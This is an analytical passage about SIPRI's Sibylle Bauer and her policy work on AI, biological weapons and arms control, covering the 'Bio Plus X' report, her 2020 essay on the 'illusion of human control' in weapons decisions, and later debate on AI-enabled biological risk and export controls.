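A change in vocabulary is weak evidence for this claim. Diplomats might talk more about deterrence because they have come to accept confrontation, or simply because Russia invaded Ukraine and they need to discuss preventing another attack. Bauer's remedy does not depend on which explanation is right. She wanted natural scientists and engineers in the discussion so that people in arms control could understand the risks of new technology without falling for hype.

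The second day of the conference was Armistice Day, and Bauer used it to argue that "nothing is inevitable", since the horrors of earlier wars had led states to create humanitarian law and arms control. Elke Schwarz had used the same words at a panel on emerging technologies, where she warned against claims that AI would win wars swiftly and decisively. Bauer ended by quoting the appeal to "remember your humanity and forget the rest" from the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned about nuclear war.

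She also thanked the EU and its member states for more than a decade of support, which she said "certainly cannot be taken for granted". That support matters to a body with no other source of income, and Peter Wagner, head of the European Commission's Foreign Policy Instruments service, had acknowledged budget constraints in his own closing remarks.

All these accounts of her speeches are summaries by people at IAI, the conference's organiser, and closing remarks are an occasion for thanks and encouragement. The accounts are good evidence of the causes she promotes as chair, such as education and work across disciplines, but her papers are a much better source for her views on particular rules.

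### Other boards, and her posts in late 2026

SIPRI's profile of Bauer mentions no other board, commission or advisory group. In January 2026 SIPRI announced that the UN Secretary-General had appointed Haggag, not Bauer, to his Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. SIPRI chairs a working group on nuclear disarmament in policy and international law at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, but it lists this as a role of the institute and does not name a person.

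Bauer again gave the closing remarks at the conference on 9–10 November 2026. SIPRI's news item of 25 November still described her as both Director of Studies and chair of the consortium, but did not report what she said (SIPRI, 2026).

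## What has she argued about AI, biology and arms control?

Bauer oversees SIPRI's research on both AI and biological weapons, and most of what she has published about AI is in two pieces. *Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, March 2019) is a report that examines whether 3D printing, AI and robotics could make biological weapons easier to develop and use, and whether existing rules were adequate to address that risk. In July 2020 she published an essay of her own on new technology and arms control.

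### "Bio Plus X"

Brockmann was the lead author. Boulanin had come to SIPRI in 2014 and worked on cyber-security and autonomous weapons. The three interviewed officials and technical experts from companies, universities and research institutes. They also drew on three background papers by specialists and on a session at a Stockholm conference in September 2018. They ran no tests of their own, so the report surveys informed opinion at the time.

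The German Federal Foreign Office paid for the report and hosted its launch at a conference on technology and arms control in Berlin on 15 March 2019. The report warns against considering technologies one at a time, but according to SIPRI (2019), the conference had four institutes each take charge of one theme. SIPRI had biotechnology, and Bauer moderated that session. Institutes in Paris, London and Berlin had missiles, cyber instruments and autonomous weapons.

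The report's central idea is convergence, the process in which separate technologies, such as biotechnology and AI, come to interact and enable one another. Brockmann and colleagues treated convergence as a spectrum and did not assume that technologies would merge into a new discipline, which is how some writers define the word. On their account, chemistry and biology have already converged a long way, while 3D printing and biology converge only in particular applications, such as printing biological materials. This looser definition suits policy better, because officials can ask who is responsible for converging technologies without waiting for a new discipline to appear.

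Bauer and her co-authors found that 3D printing could make it easier for weapon makers to obtain parts for delivery systems, AI could help them make an agent more dangerous, and robots could do laboratory work that used to need trained staff. The technologies might also allow more selective attacks. They expose biological data to theft or tampering, because much of it is now digital. Governments find the technologies hard to control, since private companies do most of the development and can send the results abroad as files.

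Bauer and her co-authors also warned against exaggerating the danger. They argued that automation simplified only some of the steps towards a weapon, and that most actors still lacked the expertise for the rest. AI might in theory help somebody design a weapon that harmed only certain people, but this would take data, know-how, facilities and time, and there were much simpler ways to kill.

The qualification "most actors" is important because the claim is reassuring about amateurs and most terrorist groups, but much less so about a government that employs its own biologists. The main instrument for restraining governments is the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons.

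AI could also help defenders detect an outbreak earlier or show whether it was natural or deliberate. But Brockmann and colleagues cited Ralf Trapp, an independent expert, who cautioned that the UN Security Council might not accept a machine-learning system's conclusions as evidence that a state had used a biological weapon, because people often cannot follow how the system reaches them.

### Poorly connected rules

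The report's main conclusion was that existing rules were "ill-equipped" to deal with these risks comprehensively. Treaties and other agreements interacted much less than the technologies they covered. In SIPRI's press release, *Emerging technologies pose challenges to the control of biological weapons* (2019), Brockmann and Boulanin described the risks, while Bauer said that treaties and ministries did not match "today's technical realities". Nearly the same phrase appears in the report and in her 2020 essay. The report does not list authors for individual chapters, but Bauer clearly shared this part of its diagnosis.

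The Biological Weapons Convention was the main example. It bans any biological agent that has no peaceful justification, however it is made, so new technology does not make the ban obsolete. But the treaty lacked people whose job was to track changes in technology. Its support unit had three staff, and in 2018 governments had to shorten a meeting because so many had not paid their contributions. Governments could submit papers on scientific developments, but the same few did so each time. Scientists and companies were mostly limited to side events.

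The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts who serve in a personal capacity, report regularly on new science and can bring in others for particular questions. Brockmann and colleagues recommended a similar board for the biological treaty, with members from fields beyond biology. Other experts had already argued for something similar, and most member states seemed to favour a better science review, but they could not agree on the practical arrangements.

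Export controls had a similar problem. Several groups of states keep overlapping lists of controlled goods, but the groups have different members and had resisted discussing the lists together. A list might cover a laser in a 3D printer because of its use in conventional weapons, without anyone having considered its use in biological ones. Scientists also needed clearer guidance on what counted as "basic research", which is exempt from controls, a question Bauer knew from the review of the EU's dual-use rules.

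The report made 17 recommendations. It called for each government to set up a "Biology Plus X" working group with officials from the foreign, economic, health and science ministries and from licensing and enforcement offices. Governments should also identify the universities and companies working in the relevant fields, and audit more of those companies, the report said. It proposed that treaty meetings record proposals that fail to win consensus, so that one objection could not keep them off the record, and that universities teach research ethics and biosafety to all science students. For cloud laboratories, whose customers order robotic experiments over the internet, it suggested guidance on screening customers.

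These proposals are sensible, and the working group would be cheap. But the authors did not rank them or estimate their cost, which is a weakness because they had just described a treaty that lacked the money for its own meetings.

### The essay of July 2020

In February 2020 Bauer and Dan Smith, then SIPRI's Director, chaired a roundtable on AI and strategic stability at the Munich Security Conference. Participants discussed whether AI would help weaker nuclear powers catch up or would strengthen the dominance of the leading ones. Bauer (2020) set out her own views more fully that July in *New technologies and armament*.

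She blamed the collapse of arms control agreements on rivalry between the great powers, which she thought would have damaged them even without new technology. But technology did affect how well such agreements worked. She was also wary of the word "emerging", since AI dates from the 1950s. The important moment for arms control is when somebody finds a military use for it. She thought the nine-point scale that scientists use to rate a technology's maturity could help here, though people in arms control seldom mention it.

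Bauer then described five features of technological change. The first was the blurring of distinctions, such as those between war and peace or nuclear and conventional weapons. A cyberattack may come when nobody is formally at war, and some missiles can carry either kind of warhead. She thought this blurring made the laws of war harder to interpret but did not fundamentally change them.

She then discussed how technologies interact, the subject of "Bio Plus X". Genetic sequences can travel as digital files, for example, so a weakness in cyber-security can create a biological risk. The third feature she discussed was the spread of technology to more countries, companies, universities and amateurs. In her view, arms control therefore had to involve more people without discouraging peaceful research.

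She wrote that people both overestimate and underestimate the effects of the speed of change, and that the relationship between humans and machines might matter more. The last feature was more hopeful, because drones could help inspectors check whether someone had used chemical weapons in a war zone such as Syria, and blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard to alter unnoticed, might be useful in export control.

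In the passage on speed, Bauer argued that a person may have the formal power to decide whether to use a weapon but receive too much information, in too little time, to think carefully. She called this, "provocatively", the "illusion of human control". For example, an officer might have four minutes to assess a warning that software has compiled from hundreds of sensors, with no way to check it before accepting or rejecting it. The officer's decision would satisfy a rule that merely requires a human to approve each attack, but the rule would achieve very little.

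Others have since made related points. According to Castelli, Branka Marijan argued at the EU consortium's November 2025 conference that AI can shape a decision without making it, and asked how rules could cover such influence. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* notes that states generally agree on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions but have no consensus on what this means. Bauer's essay does not settle the question either, since it gives no test of how much time or understanding a person needs to have real control.

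She used the German word *Entschleunigung* for her remedy, which was to slow decisions down. She mentioned a proposal to ban nuclear-armed cruise missiles. She did not explain the reasoning, but presumably a government that saw a cruise missile coming would then have less reason to fear a nuclear attack and could take longer to respond. A country that slows down alone, however, may put itself at a disadvantage. Bauer answered that rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents and miscalculation, and that arms control talks build trust and keep channels open when other diplomacy fails. That is plausible, but it depends on governments fearing an accident more than they fear responding too slowly.

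She also argued against "stovepipes", the separate compartments in which ministries, university faculties and treaty bodies deal with nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons. New agreements could start from a principle such as human control or the protection of civilians. This would suit AI, which can be part of almost any weapon. But compliance can be easier to check when a treaty covers a specific type of weapon, because inspectors can look for a banned chemical, while it is much less clear what they would look for under a treaty on human control. Bauer wanted to keep and adjust the existing agreements as well as add new ones, so her case is strongest as an argument for getting specialists to talk to each other.

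### Could export controls restrain autonomous weapons?

Bauer's most specific suggestion came from export control, her own field. She wrote that states could perhaps agree on something like the catch-all control for autonomous weapons "beyond any form of human control". She offered this as a possible inspiration and did not draft a rule.

Suppose a company makes cameras with software that recognises vehicles. Farms and ports buy them, so putting them on a control list would burden a lot of harmless trade. A foreign drone manufacturer then orders 500, and an intelligence service learns that it is building a weapon that will choose and attack targets without supervision. Under the rule, the government could tell the company it needed a licence and then refuse to grant one. Officials would not have to predict which components mattered, which is an advantage when the technology changes so fast.

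But the rule would miss many cases. A country that designed, built and used such a weapon at home would export nothing, and the countries most able to do this are also the ones whose weapons matter most. The rule also could not control software that is already free online, or a weapon that left the factory with a human operator and had that operator removed by a later update. Officials would also need evidence of what the buyer intended, and Bauer's studies of prosecutions show how hard that is to get even for missile parts.

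The wording is also a problem, because somebody nearly always switches a weapon on or chooses where to send it, so very few weapons are beyond "any form" of human control. A drone whose operator had two seconds to approve each strike would not be covered, although it is a clear example of Bauer's illusion. A broader test would cover more weapons, but governments would find it harder to agree on. A catch-all control for biological weapons can rely on a treaty that bans them. In 2020 no such treaty existed for autonomous weapons, so states would first have had to agree on what they objected to.

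Bauer noted in 2020 that EU governments had discussed end-use controls connected with human rights abuses but had not agreed on any. A year later they adopted one for surveillance technology, which is an encouraging precedent. SIPRI staff have continued to work on the link between export controls and AI. SIPRI reported that Bromley and Jules Palayer spoke on a panel about using export control law to promote the responsible use of military AI.

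Bauer's other proposals would fill some of the gaps. In a legal review, a state checks whether a new weapon complies with the laws of war. These reviews can cover weapons the state builds for itself, but only some states have a legal duty to carry them out. Bauer suggested that states could also review other harmful capabilities and consider effects outside armed conflict. The weakness is that the state that wants the weapon also judges it. Codes of conduct can influence scientists, companies and amateur researchers before there is a weapon to review or export, but only those willing to follow them.

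### AI and biological risk since 2019

The assessment of AI in "Bio Plus X" is now out of date. Brockmann and colleagues discussed AI mainly as a way to analyse data, so the user still had to supply the expertise. Large language models have since raised the possibility that AI could supply some of it. "Bio Plus X" did allow for change, stating that further advances could "decisively amplify" the simplification it described, but its view of what stopped most actors in 2019 is poor evidence about 2026.

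Specialists disagree about how much AI has changed the threat from bioweapons. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, describes the concern that language models could give more people the knowledge to work with dangerous pathogens, but considers AI's contribution to bioweapons a distant possibility. Richard Moulange is more worried. In *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, he puts the probability of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1–2 per cent and expects the annual risk to rise significantly. His figure is in line with a survey of experts, but it is a judgement, because nobody can calculate a rate for something that has never happened. The two views are closer than they sound, since many people would call a 1 per cent chance remote, even though it is a very large risk if the result could be worse than COVID-19.

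The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* is closer to the position Bauer and her co-authors took in 2019. It argues that how much AI helps depends on the stage of the work and on what the people involved can already do, and that they still have to test their designs in the real world. Wheeler, in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, reviews protein-design tools and finds both great promise and serious security concerns. At the 2025 conference, Cyril Martel warned that AI and synthetic biology could make biological weapons easier to produce and more useful, and that export controls alone would not be enough.

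The 2019 report rightly examined which steps a technology makes easier, and for whom, but its assessment of AI needs to be redone. The consortium that Bauer chairs has begun this work. A compendium published by SIPRI (2025), based on briefs that other authors wrote for EU seminars, calls for a "nuanced and evidence-based" understanding of how AI might help people to use disease as a weapon. Brockmann has also continued to work on the subject, and in May 2025 SIPRI published his paper with Lauriane Héau and Giovanna Maletta on cloud laboratories and export controls.

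*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley 2026), a SIPRI paper published in March 2026, develops the hopeful side of the argument by examining how AI and shared digital ledgers could help the people who enforce the rules. AI could look for anomalies in laboratory records, help exporters work out whether an item needs a licence, and flag inconsistencies in the reports that governments submit under the Biological Weapons Convention. Ledgers could help authenticate export documents, much as Bauer suggested in one line about blockchain in 2020. Some regulated industries already use AI to spot anomalies, but nobody has yet used these tools for reporting under the convention. Smith and colleagues also worry about accountability and about poorer countries that could not afford the systems. They mention the risk of misuse but do not try to measure it, so their paper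 does not update the 2019 assessment.

The EU is considering a much firmer measure than the self-regulation that "Bio Plus X" recommended to companies. In SIPRI's *Combating new bioweapon risks* (2026), an interview from September, Miranda Smith explains that the proposed European Biotech Act would require suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen orders. She says these would be the first such binding rules for everyone selling into a single market. Her example of the risk is a Canadian team that reconstructed the horsepox virus in 2017 from DNA it had ordered commercially. The team needed specialist skills and had no help from AI, so the case for screening does not depend on who is right about language models.

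Most of the Act is about making European biotechnology more competitive. Smith finds it telling that such an important biosecurity measure comes from market pressure rather than arms control negotiations. The European Parliament was aiming to vote in December 2026, but members had tabled thousands of amendments and Smith said the date could shift.

The advisory board has made less progress. At the November 2025 conference, Ambassador Leonardo Bencini said that governments had moved towards a science and technology mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention, but that even small budget increases required difficult negotiations. Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer was cautiously optimistic that states could finish the work before their next review conference. In March 2026 Smith and colleagues were still asking governments to create "structured spaces for innovation and dialogue" within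 the treaty. The obstacles are much the same as in 2019, when the idea had broad support but no agreed form or funding.

Bauer has said little in public about AI since 2020. The July 2020 essay is the latest outside publication SIPRI lists for her. The consortium's 2023 conference had sessions on AI in warfare and on biotechnology, but Herrera reports no remarks by her on either subject. Her 2025 call to involve scientists and engineers is good advice on how to assess the danger, but she has not published a new assessment.
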